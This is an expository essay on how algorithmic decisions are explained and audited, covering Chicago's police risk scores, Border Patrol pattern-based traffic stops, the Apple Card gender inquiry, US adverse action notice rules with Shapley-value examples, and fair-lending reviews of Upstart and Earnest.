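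Wernick looked the teenager up in the full version of the list and said his score was high because a relatively large number of the people arrested with him had been involved in shootings. He said the model first scored everyone on their own record and then adjusted the scores based on their associates, and that the published data left out this adjustment. The regression could therefore be accurate for nearly everyone and still give a false explanation of this teenager's score of 500, attributing it to his age and record when the main cause was that people arrested with him had been involved in shootings.

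Wernick's account is hard to verify. The police said in 2016 that version 1 was based on links to homicide victims and that version 5 relied on a person's own recent record. The Inspector General also found that training material listing arrests with other high-risk people as an input was out of date by version 5. Wernick designed the model and presumably knew what it did, but outsiders could not tell whether he or the police were right without access to the algorithm.

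The published file also didn't show when in the four years each incident had happened, although the model gave recent incidents more weight. It listed the trend in criminal activity as a number between −8.2 and 7.3, which the department had calculated but never explained. A surrogate can show that such a number matters a great deal, but not what it means.

Posadas concluded that a third of the people in the file had never been arrested, whereas the Inspector General reported that everyone with a score had at least one arrest. The Inspector General had internal records and so is more likely to be right. Perhaps the public file left out some kinds of arrest.

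Police officers, unlike the people they scored, could get an explanation. Their computer display had a tab with graphs that Wernick said explained why the model had produced a given score. The graphs don't seem to have helped much. One district commander told the Inspector General that about 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were gang members. In the department's own published data, the figure was 16.3 percent. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3, and two commanders knew of no formal training.

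### RAND, the police reply and the Inspector General

Jessica Saunders and colleagues at RAND evaluated the first version in 2016. They compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but the police were more likely to arrest them for one. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do about the people on their lists.

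The RAND researchers tested whether using the list reduced violence, and the list could have picked out the right people without helping them. Their result therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm failed, though critics often cite it as proof. The Chicago Police Department pointed this out in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), quoting a sentence in which the researchers said that they had not evaluated the model's validity.

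The rest of the department's reply is less convincing. It said the findings were no longer relevant because it now used version 5, which was "more than 3 times as accurate", and that repeated quantitative evaluations had confirmed the model's accuracy. The Inspector General later found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department's claim and the Inspector General's finding could both be true if the university had run the evaluations itself, but then the only evidence for the improved model came from the people who built it. Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois complained that whenever outsiders criticised the list, the department replied that they were talking about the old version.

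The new version soon had problems too. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect new arrests or injuries during that time. People who had gone four years without an arrest should have been taken off the list, but they kept their scores. The records also included crimes dated after the supposed offender's death, and they showed some people with more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected only a small share of the list.

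A more serious flaw was that the model treated an arrest as proof of guilt, even if a court acquitted the person or prosecutors dropped the charges. A high score could lead to a visit, and someone who had been visited could face harsher charges after a later arrest. The Inspector General therefore warned that the program may in effect have punished people for crimes they had not been convicted of.

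Explaining people's scores to them would have exposed some of these faults. A man who saw that his score included a violent arrest could have replied that he was acquitted, and he could have seen from the score's date that it was two years old. Chicago's list is a better argument for individual explanations than PredPol is. But individual explanations would not have exposed the lack of evaluation or the spread of the scores to other agencies. Senior police staff told the Inspector General that no outside body had access to the scores, although the county sheriff had a data-sharing agreement and the mayor's office and the state's attorney also received scores.

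Version 6, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, replaced the scores with broader risk tiers in January 2019 and no longer used drug arrests or gang affiliation. By March it covered 313,513 people. The police shut it down on 1 November, a month after the end of the $3.8 million in federal grants that had paid for the models. In non-binding recommendations, the Inspector General said any future program should distinguish arrests from convictions, limit access to the results and test its accuracy continuously.

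### Traffic stops that begin with a prediction

Police visited at least some of the people on Chicago's list, but drivers whom the US Border Patrol flags are usually not told. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how the system works. Cameras along the roads, some of them hidden in traffic barrels, photograph number plates, and software converts each image into a plate number and a location. Over time this creates a record of where a vehicle goes. An algorithm looks for unusual patterns, such as a quick trip to the border region and back, and flags the vehicle for an agent to examine. The agent may then ask local police to stop it. The reporters could not find out exactly what the algorithm counts as a quick trip or an odd route.

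The local officer looks for a traffic violation and gives that as the reason for the stop. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because they wall off the federal tip from the public record. In February 2025, at the Border Patrol's request, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Gutierrez Lugo was delivering parcels from South Carolina. A search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges. His employer said the money came from customers and estimated the legal fees at $20,000.

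There is little evidence on how often the flags are right. A former agent in California claimed an 85 percent success rate in finding contraband after he learned which patterns were suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no seizures based on license plate patterns alone. Joel Babb, a Texas deputy who had just searched a car and found nothing, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". All three accounts are anecdotes, and they may describe different kinds of stops.

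The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, replied that it uses license plate readers under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and that, for national security reasons, it does not discuss operational details. Four days after the report, Senator Markey's office (2025) asked the agency whether it had tested the algorithm's accuracy, how many flags had led to stops or arrests, and how many had been unjustified. The deadline for a reply was 15 December 2025, and no public answer is known.

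404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (September 2026) identified Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which analyse financial records and pass names to local police. Their targets are not suspects in any particular crime. A state police sergeant in Montana stopped one target, Kyle Olson, citing an obstructed number plate. Olson was bringing cannabis products home to Wisconsin from his job at a licensed farm in California, and he now faces charges of drunk or drugged driving and of possession with intent to distribute.

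According to a document in Olson's case, the real reason for the stop was that a Border Patrol analyst had found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and reviewed Olson's arrest history. It is unclear how much of this came from software and how much from the analyst's own judgment. The tip led to drugs, but judging the method's reliability also requires a count of the searches that found nothing.

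In a statement that The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* reprints, Customs and Border Protection told 404 Media that its work complies with the law and with privacy and oversight requirements, but refused to discuss its methods, data sources or "targeting criteria". According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, the agency also would not say whether it gets warrants for the financial data, or whether it has such teams in any of its 20 sectors nationwide besides the two that 404 Media identified.

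### Why drivers can't ask for the reasons

A refused borrower knows there is a decision to question, but a driver who asks why the police stopped the car may not learn about the decision that led to the stop. The officer can answer "speeding" and leave out the earlier decision to pick out that car. The stated reason may even be true, since Gutierrez Lugo's recorded speed, for example, was above the limit.

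The officer may not know much about that decision either. The Montana sergeant wrote that the analyst had told him of "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking", which is a conclusion without the evidence for it. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an Immigration and Customs Enforcement officer testified that a raid was based on a lead from a program called ELITE and that he did not know what data its recommendations were based on.

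Police reports also hide the tip. Babb testified that he writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports when another agency has prompted a stop. Lawyers use the term "parallel construction" for building a second, ordinary-looking trail of evidence. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its hidden cameras. The agency also told local governments in Arizona and Texas to withhold records that the reporters had requested under state law.

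The role of predictions in these stops has come out mainly in court, as Laperruque notes, or because a driver asked questions. Olson got the analyst's account because prosecutors had charged him. When police search a driver and let them go, there is no criminal case, so no prosecutor has to hand over documents. Innocent drivers are therefore the least likely to learn that a prediction led to their stop. Court records also make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because a flag that leads to drugs produces a case file and a mistaken one usually doesn't.

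Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, reports for the ACLU that an officer stopped Grace Knowles during a road trip in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He asked her to prove that she had been in New Orleans, and she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum there. He then told her that her plate had come up with suspicious travel patterns, and that he had thought she was lying because he had no camera sightings of her in the city. Knowles could easily fill this gap in the data once he asked for proof, but she learned why she had been flagged only because he chose to tell her. Stanley has only her account of the conversation, and it is uncertain which agency's system the officer was using. Flock Safety, which sells plate readers to police departments, was advertising alerts for suspicious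 travel patterns by July 2025, so the technology is not confined to federal agencies.

One driver, Alek Schott of Houston, has won in court. In 2022 Babb stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, after Schott had driven to a town about 80 miles from the border, stayed the night and driven back. Deputies held him for more than an hour and found nothing. Schott sued. Babb had deleted a group chat with federal agents from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages. On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable, his lawyers at the Institute for Justice announced in *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026).

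According to Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. It did not depend on whether the Border Patrol's suspicion was reasonable. Babb had said that Schott drifted over a lane line, but Babb's own dashboard camera showed otherwise. Under a 1996 Supreme Court decision, *Whren v. United States*, a genuine traffic violation justifies a stop whatever the officer's real motive. If Schott had touched the line, he would probably have had no case against the stop itself, and the county would not have had to explain to him why the Border Patrol was interested in his car.

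## The Apple Card complaints of 2019

Apple launched the Apple Card credit card with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. Apple advertised it as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs wrote the lending policy and set each customer's credit limit. Unlike most drivers whom the Border Patrol flags, these customers knew about the decision and could ask for the reasons. The trouble began when customer service could not explain the decisions.

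On 7 November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson called the Apple Card a "sexist program" on Twitter. His credit limit was 20 times that of his wife, Jamie, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. The bank had refused her request for a higher limit. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote in *About the Apple Card* that she had no debts, had never paid late and had a higher credit score than her husband. Representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score".

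Other customers reported similar gaps, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, the limit of Wozniak's wife, Janet Hill, was a tenth of his. Within days Goldman Sachs reviewed the files of Hill and Jamie Heinemeier Hansson and raised their limits to match their husbands'. Heinemeier Hansson wrote that her increase also came "without any real explanation" and that it made her feel guilty about her privilege.

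Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 2,408 tweets about the Apple Card case. They compared the case with complaints about Twitter's photo-cropping program, which users could test by uploading two faces and seeing which one it kept. Apple Card customers mostly relied on accounts of their own experience, because a woman couldn't resubmit her application as a man to see whether her credit limit rose.

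Cathy O'Neil, whose book had made credit scoring a standard example, told Mak (2019), in *It's This Invisible System of Harm*, that she wasn't ready to call this gender discrimination because "we just have two data points". Settling the question would require statistics on all applicants, which she thought only the companies using the algorithm could produce.

### The regulator's test

The New York State Department of Financial Services announced an inquiry two days after the first tweet. Its superintendent, Linda Lacewell, said the state's ban on discrimination applied to an algorithm "as with any other method of determining creditworthiness", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019). The department published its results sixteen months later in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

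The Department looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex in lending decisions. Disparate impact arises when a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes, whatever the lender intended. Investigators read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. They also used regression to analyse the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints.

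Reporters had used regression in Chicago to work out what drove the police scores. Here the purpose was to see whether sex still made a difference once other factors had been taken into account. The Department didn't publish its equation, but O'Neil's auditing firm sets out a simple version for car insurance in ORCAA's *Explainable Fairness* (2022). Adapted to credit limits, it would look like this:

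limit = c + β₁ × woman + β₂ × credit score + β₃ × income + … + ε

"Woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and ε is the part of the limit that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient of interest, β₁, is the average difference in limit between women and men with the same score and income. Suppose men's limits average $6,000 and women's $5,000, women's scores average 20 points lower, and incomes are equal. If each point adds $50 to the limit, the scores account for the whole gap and β₁ is zero. If each point adds only $30, the scores account for $600 of the gap and β₁ is −$400, which ORCAA would call an unexplained disparity.

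A large sample makes this test far more sensitive than a comparison of couples. If 200,000 applicants received cards, half of them women, and limits typically differed by $5,000 from what the other factors predicted, the margin of error on β₁ would be about $45 either way. The test would very likely detect an average gap of $100.

The Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact. Banking Dive mentioned only intent in the lead of its news brief, reporting that Goldman Sachs "did not intentionally discriminate".

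### Why spouses can get different limits

Many of the people who complained believed that spouses who share their finances should get the same credit terms. Lenders don't have to offer them the same terms, because each spouse has a separate credit record. If a couple pays a mortgage from a joint account but only the husband signed the mortgage, the payments build only his record. He may also have several credit cards while she has one. The Department explained that lenders may prefer the record with more kinds of well-managed debt, even if the other spouse has always paid in full and on time.

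The Apple Card application asked for income from all sources, including a spouse's. But the card did not allow authorised users, so one spouse could not spend on the other's account. Each had to apply separately and got a separate limit, which made differences between their limits easy to notice.

None of this explains Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's limit in particular. The Department didn't publish the bank's reasons in her case, and if her score was higher than her husband's, she doesn't fit the usual pattern. But there are many kinds of credit score, and some lenders calculate their own, so the score she saw may not have been the one the bank used.

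### A model that isn't given the applicant's sex

Goldman Sachs first defended itself by saying that it did not know applicants' gender or marital status. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) pointed out that this was a weak defence because other inputs can act as proxies for these traits. For example, a model that lowered the limits of people who shopped at women's clothing stores would disadvantage women even if it had no data on gender.

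Even without an obvious proxy, a model that ignores sex can underrate women. Suppose equal numbers of women and men have identical records, and 96 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men repay. A model that can't tell the women from the men will put everyone's chance of repaying at 93 percent. The women then get less credit than their repayment rate justifies, and the men get more.

A study in the Dominican Republic may show something similar. According to MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), researchers trained one model on data from 20,000 low-income people, half of them women, and another on the women alone. The second model gave 93 percent of the women more credit than the first. These results were preliminary. The first model also received gender as an input, so the experiment didn't directly test what happens when a lender leaves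 gender out.

Kelley and Ovchinnikov provide more direct evidence in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, which simulated different legal regimes using data from a global online lender. Excluding gender made discrimination worse, according to the summary in *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021). In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess ran another simulation with real mortgage data and concluded that forbidding inputs does not ensure equal prices and can widen the gaps between groups.

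These findings don't show that Goldman Sachs's model was unfair. A model that omits sex may or may not treat men and women equally, so someone has to examine the outcomes. Lenders can't simply add sex to the model, because US law has barred them from considering it since 1974. Sean Higgins, a researcher on the Dominican study, told MIT Technology Review that he favoured changing the law. The law professor Andrew Selbst warned that a change would let bad actors use sex and race in ways that are very hard to police.

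The same problem complicates the regression. If the analyst controls for every input the model uses, β₁ will be close to zero for almost any model that omits sex, including the one that penalises customers of women's clothing stores. To detect that proxy, the analyst has to judge that shopping habits aren't a legitimate reason for a lower limit and leave them out of the controls. The bias in the repayment example is harder to detect. Women and men with the same record get the same limit, so β₁ is zero, and only a comparison with later repayments would show that the model underrates women.

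### Objections to the inquiry

Readers of the New York report can't tell how demanding its test was, because the Department published neither its list of controls nor its estimate of any gap. It also didn't explain how it identified which applicants were women, when the bank said it didn't know their gender. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes missing data of this kind as a common problem, which investigators often get around by guessing group membership from names and addresses. Wrong guesses tend to make a real gap look smaller than it is.

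A second objection is that a regression that treats the credit score as a legitimate factor will not count bias already in the score. Chien and colleagues use the term "cascading" bias for discrimination that enters one score and passes into every decision that relies on it. The Department made much the same point about its own findings. It gave the example of payday lenders, which often report unpaid loans but typically not repaid ones, so borrowing from them can damage a customer's credit record but will not usually improve it. It added that most of the people who complained already had good access to credit, and that its findings did not disprove wider inequality in lending.

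Chien and colleagues also discuss the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Several models can be about equally accurate and still produce different gaps between groups, so a lender might be able to reduce a gap with little loss of accuracy. The Department did not report searching for such a model. Under US law, however, less discriminatory alternatives normally come up only after someone has shown a disparate impact, and the Department had found none.

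The inquiry used data that nobody on Twitter could have obtained, and it covered rejected applicants as well as cardholders. The unit that ran the regression examines every bank chartered by the state and had found improper practices at other lenders the previous year, so a finding in the bank's favor was not automatic. The inquiry is good evidence that the bank did not give women worse terms than men with similar credit records, but much weaker evidence about whether those records are a fair basis for lending.

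The Department concluded only that it had found no evidence of violations, but some later accounts claim more. Arkoudas, in *On AI Ethics and Regulation*, a long argument against most AI regulation, says the results showed that the algorithm "would not produce disparate impacts". In the Department's report, those words describe the aim of Goldman Sachs's internal fair lending program.

Such a program offers limited reassurance. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people in the field, found that lenders test for discrimination but their methods vary widely. Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, an essay by a member of the research team, adds that much of the work goes into writing documents that justify a disparity to an examiner rather than into reducing the disparity.

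### Missing reasons and tested outcomes

The customers' first complaint was that they were not given reasons, and the Department largely agreed. US law requires lenders that refuse credit to give their reasons in an adverse action notice, but the Department said lenders did not have to explain the size of the limits they grant. New cardholders also had to wait six months before they could appeal. The Department blamed pressure to launch by a set date, and thought the bank had not prepared for the possibility that its complex model would surprise people.

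When the Department asked about the people who had complained to it, Goldman Sachs identified the factors behind every decision, such as income, debts or missed payments, and the Department found none of them unlawful. RAND had therefore been wrong to assume in 2019 that the companies were using a black box "with no capability to produce an explanation". The bank could have given its customers the same explanations, which would probably have prevented much of the anger. The Apple Card thus differs from most cases as Arkoudas sees them, since he holds that explaining algorithms is usually neither technically possible nor necessary.

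An explanation could not have settled whether the card discriminated, though. If the bank had told a woman that her limit was low because she had only one other card, she would have known what counted against her, but not whether men with one other card got the same limit. The regression showed whether they did, without anyone having to follow the model's calculations. Gillis and Spiess similarly argue that automated pricing is hard to scrutinise because it is complex, but that a regulator can run the same pricing rule on many applicants and compare the results.

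Goldman Sachs dropped the six-month wait in November 2019, and Apple later published a general account of how the bank set credit terms. In June 2020 the companies introduced Path to Apple Card, which gave some rejected applicants steps to take to get approved, such as reducing their debts. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 had been approved. The program would not have helped Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, who already had a card and wanted to know why her limit was so low.

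The inquiry led to no new legal duty to explain credit limits, and federal support for testing outcomes has since shrunk. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn it, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. New York still has its own fair lending law, but a lender elsewhere that says its model does not use an applicant's sex may now face less federal pressure to show how women fare.

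## Reasons for refusing a loan in the United States

Goldman Sachs had to give reasons to the Apple Card applicants it turned down, but it did not have to explain the limits it gave customers. A US lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and a refusal must come with the reasons or with notice of the right to ask for them. This duty is decades older than machine learning in lending. It comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop discrimination by lenders, and from Regulation B, the detailed rules under that Act.

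O'Shaughnessy describes the duty to give reasons as a way to educate borrowers, so that they can improve their credit or correct a mistake, and to deter discrimination. The Senate argued in 1976 that creditors who know they must explain their decisions will "effectively be discouraged from discriminatory practices". An officer of one lender has said that the duty still works this way, because it makes developers ask whether they are comfortable telling the world what they rely on. Other analysts think the notices are rarely clear or practical enough to help anyone.

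The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011, sets out what a notice must contain in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must disclose the principal reasons for the refusal, and they must be factors it actually considered or scored. There is no fixed number of reasons, though more than four are "not likely to be helpful". If the lender automatically refuses everyone with a certain negative factor, such as a bankruptcy, the notice must name that factor. The notice must include a principal reason even if the applicant can't see its connection to repaying a loan, as with the age of their car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

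A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, covers information that lenders get from others. A lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. Those factors explain the score, not the refusal, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For example, large card balances may have lowered an applicant's score, but the lender may have refused the loan because the applicant's income was too low.

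### Reasons from a points table

Many lenders have used scorecards, which are points tables that give each applicant a number of points for each factor and add them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender can compare the applicant's points with an average. Suppose a lender's pass mark is 145 and an applicant scores 110:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
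| Card balances | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 50 | 5 |

The computer ranks the factors by points lost. Each factor has a reason code, a short label tied to a standard phrase, and the notice lists the phrases for the top-ranked factors. This applicant would learn that the principal reasons were card balances and length of credit history. The five points lost for recent applications are too few to count as a principal reason.

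The applicant could have passed by reducing the card balances to an average level, which would have brought the total score to 150. A longer history alone would not have been enough. The notice doesn't have to give the points or the pass mark, so the applicant knows which factors counted but not how much to change them. A counterfactual explanation would show how much, but the law doesn't require one.

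Under the commentary, the lender can use the average points of either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either of these methods.

### Reasons from a complex model

A points table deducts the same number of points for a given card balance, whatever the applicant's other answers are. In a more complex model, a large balance may lower the score much more for someone with a short credit history than for someone with a long one, so there is no fixed deduction for that balance.

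Lenders can get around this problem with Shapley values, which come from game theory. The lender picks a comparison applicant and replaces that person's details with the real applicant's, one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. Because the size of each change depends on which details have already been replaced, the lender repeats this in every possible order and averages the results. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, suggested ranking inputs this way to write adverse action notices. Applied to the points table, with the average applicant as the comparison, the method gives the same 40, 20 and 5.

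The calculation for a model with two inputs is short enough to do by hand. Suppose an applicant has used 90 percent of their credit card limits and has a two-year credit history. The model estimates a 20 percent chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. The table compares this applicant with a typical applicant and with one who barely qualified. All the figures are invented.

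| | Typical applicant | Barely approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits used | 30% | 80% |
| Length of credit history | 8 years | 15 years |
| Predicted chance of default | 4% | 8% |
| … after changing only card use to 90% | 12% | 9% |
| … after changing only history to 2 years | 6% | 17% |
| … after changing both | 20% | 20% |
| **Shapley value of card use** | **11 points** | **2 points** |
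| **Shapley value of credit history** | **5 points** | **10 points** |

The typical applicant has a 4 percent chance of default. Changing card use first raises it to 12 percent, a step of 8 percentage points. Changing card use second, after credit history, raises it from 6 to 20 percent, a step of 14. These steps average 11. The steps for credit history are 2 and 8, which average 5. The two averages add up to the 16-point difference between the typical applicant and the refused one.

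The order of the reasons reverses when the refused applicant is compared with applicants who were barely approved. In this example, those applicants also have high card balances, but their long credit histories make up for the balances. The refused applicant differs from them in having a short history.

Both calculations are correct and use the two kinds of comparison group allowed for scoring systems under the commentary, but they could lead to quite different advice. If the applicant cut card use to 30 percent, the predicted chance of default would fall to 6 percent and the lender would approve the loan. An applicant whose notice listed only the length of credit history might think they had to wait for years. A lender can avoid this problem by listing both inputs when a model has only two, but if the model has fifty and the notice has room for four, the choice of comparison group can determine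 which reasons the lender leaves out.

Real calculations average the results over many comparison applicants. They also need shortcuts, since even ten inputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Hall and Gill worked for H2O.ai, which makes machine-learning software, but Hall and colleagues were careful not to oversell the method. In one of their examples, Shapley values showed that a model trained on public credit card data relied heavily on whether the customer's latest payment was late. The values could not show that this was a mistake, but a separate check of the model's errors did, because the model often failed to predict defaults by people who had just paid on time.

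### A test of Upstart with one borrower and many colleges

Upstart, an online lending platform launched in 2014, uses machine learning to approve and price loans. Its model has used the applicant's education as well as the usual credit data, with the aim of approving more people who have little credit history. In 2017 the CFPB told Upstart that it had no present intention of taking action against it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Upstart agreed to report data on its lending in return.

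The Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit group, was not reassured by the little the CFPB had published about those data. It objected that the published results compared Upstart's model with a hypothetical one based on FICO scores, which couldn't isolate the effect of education. So it ran its own test. According to KPBS (2020), the group applied for dozens of loans while posing as a 24-year-old man in New York and changed only his college. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) gives the details. The fictional borrower was an analyst who earned $50,000 a year, had $5,000 in savings and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. For a five-year loan, Upstart quoted these terms:

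| College | Annual rate, including fee | Fee | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

Howard is a historically Black university, and New Mexico State has a large share of Hispanic students. The Howard graduate would have repaid about $3,500 more than the New York University graduate. Because the fee came out of the loan, the Howard graduate would also have had $729 less to put towards the old debts. On a three-year loan, the difference in repayments was $583.

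The test is good evidence that the choice of college changed the price of a loan for an otherwise identical borrower, but weaker evidence about race. The Center published quotes for only three colleges, though it said the others were consistent with them, and a borrower from a mostly white college whose graduates earn little might have received a quote like the one for Howard. Upstart disputed the findings. The Center also objected more broadly that it is unfair to charge people more because of who their classmates were, and this objection doesn't depend on the racial pattern.

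A notice of reasons would not have revealed the price difference, because these were all offers. Upstart's *No-Action Letter Application* (2020) lists an adverse action notice among its disclosures, but only for cases of adverse action. If Upstart had refused a Howard graduate mainly because of the college, the notice would have had to include that reason. The graduate would then have known that the college counted, which Upstart had already publicised, but not what the same person would have paid with a degree from New York University. The Center found that out by changing one answer on a web form, in effect producing a counterfactual explanation from outside the company.

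### The monitor's findings

In December 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart gave the firm and its statisticians access to its model and data. Few lenders have given such access to outsiders who then published their findings.

Upstart had already changed how it used education. It had been grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren had warned that this could lead to discrimination, because minority students disproportionately attend colleges with lower scores. Upstart switched to grouping colleges by their graduates' average income and adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to the same racial group. It compared these colleges with each other, so if a college's graduates earned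 10 percent more than the average for such colleges, it was treated the same as any other college 10 percent above the average for its own group. Howard would qualify for the adjustment, but New Mexico State apparently would not, since its largest racial group made up only about 59 percent of its students.

In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor, Relman Colfax, first looked for close proxies, which are inputs that improve the model's predictions solely or largely because they are correlated with a characteristic such as race. It found no evidence of any for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was at least 62, but that did not seem to be why they helped to predict repayment. The monitor tested inputs one at a time, so it could not rule out that the model combined several harmless inputs into a proxy.

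The monitor then compared outcomes using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 40 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.8. The monitor considered a disparity large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.9. In data from 2021 and early 2022, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.9, but the ratios for Hispanic and female applicants were not.

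New York's regression for the Apple Card compared people with similar credit records. The monitor, Relman Colfax, deliberately did not adjust for credit records, because even a legitimate credit factor may have a less harmful substitute. The ratio therefore doesn't show that Upstart treated equally creditworthy people differently, and Relman Colfax said that such gaps are not unusual in credit models. It also found some differences in interest rates, but none exceeded its threshold for prices. These findings neither confirm nor refute the Center's test, which compared identical borrowers and used a version of the model that Upstart had since changed.

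The notices would not have shown the approval gap. A refused applicant might have read "insufficient credit history", which could have been true, without learning how many other applicants Upstart had approved.

### The dispute over less discriminatory alternatives

Under the disparate impact doctrine that the monitor applied, a lender can defend a gap by showing that its model serves a legitimate business need. The defence fails if another model would serve that need with a smaller gap. The monitor searched for such a model by trying different settings and combinations of inputs, and found one that would probably have been viable. Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended that the company use the same method on later versions.

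Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not its test of whether an alternative model is accurate enough. Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, but its real performance could be anywhere from 78 to 82 because of chance differences between groups of borrowers. An alternative scores 79. The monitor would accept it because 79 is within the range of uncertainty that the lender already accepts. Upstart would run both models on the same borrowers. If the alternative scored 0.7 to 1.3 lower almost every time, Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate and reject it.

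Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether one model is more accurate than the other. But a difference can be real and still too small to matter to the business, as the monitor argued. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) adds that an existing model usually wins on the chosen measure of accuracy because its developers built it to do well on that measure. If an alternative has to match its accuracy exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, however many tests they run.

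Upstart replied that, unlike an ordinary bank, it depends on money from outside lenders and investors, who are highly sensitive to errors in predicting both defaults and early repayments. The monitor's tests of the effect on the business had mixed results, which gives this argument some support. But the monitor also found that an alternative model could be essentially indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting defaults alone. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but added that a court might also require lenders to accept a larger loss of accuracy than it had proposed.

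The monitoring ended in March 2024 without agreement. According to a statement on Upstart's website, the company offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the approval gaps, but the monitor did not check this. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use its new technique only where the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.8, and an older search method for ratios between 0.8 and 0.9.

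### Earnest's college data and faulty notices

Earnest, a student loan company founded in 2013, also judged applicants partly by their college. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell. The settlement document, her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, records that Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law. The company said it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, so no court has weighed the evidence.

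Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the cohort default rate, a government figure for how often a college's borrowers default. An applicant with a spotless record could lose points because others from the same college had not repaid. The attorney general's office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, though it published no figure for the difference. The Student Borrower Protection Center had pointed out the CFPB's 2012 warning that using this rate could reduce minority borrowers' access to credit and raise their costs.

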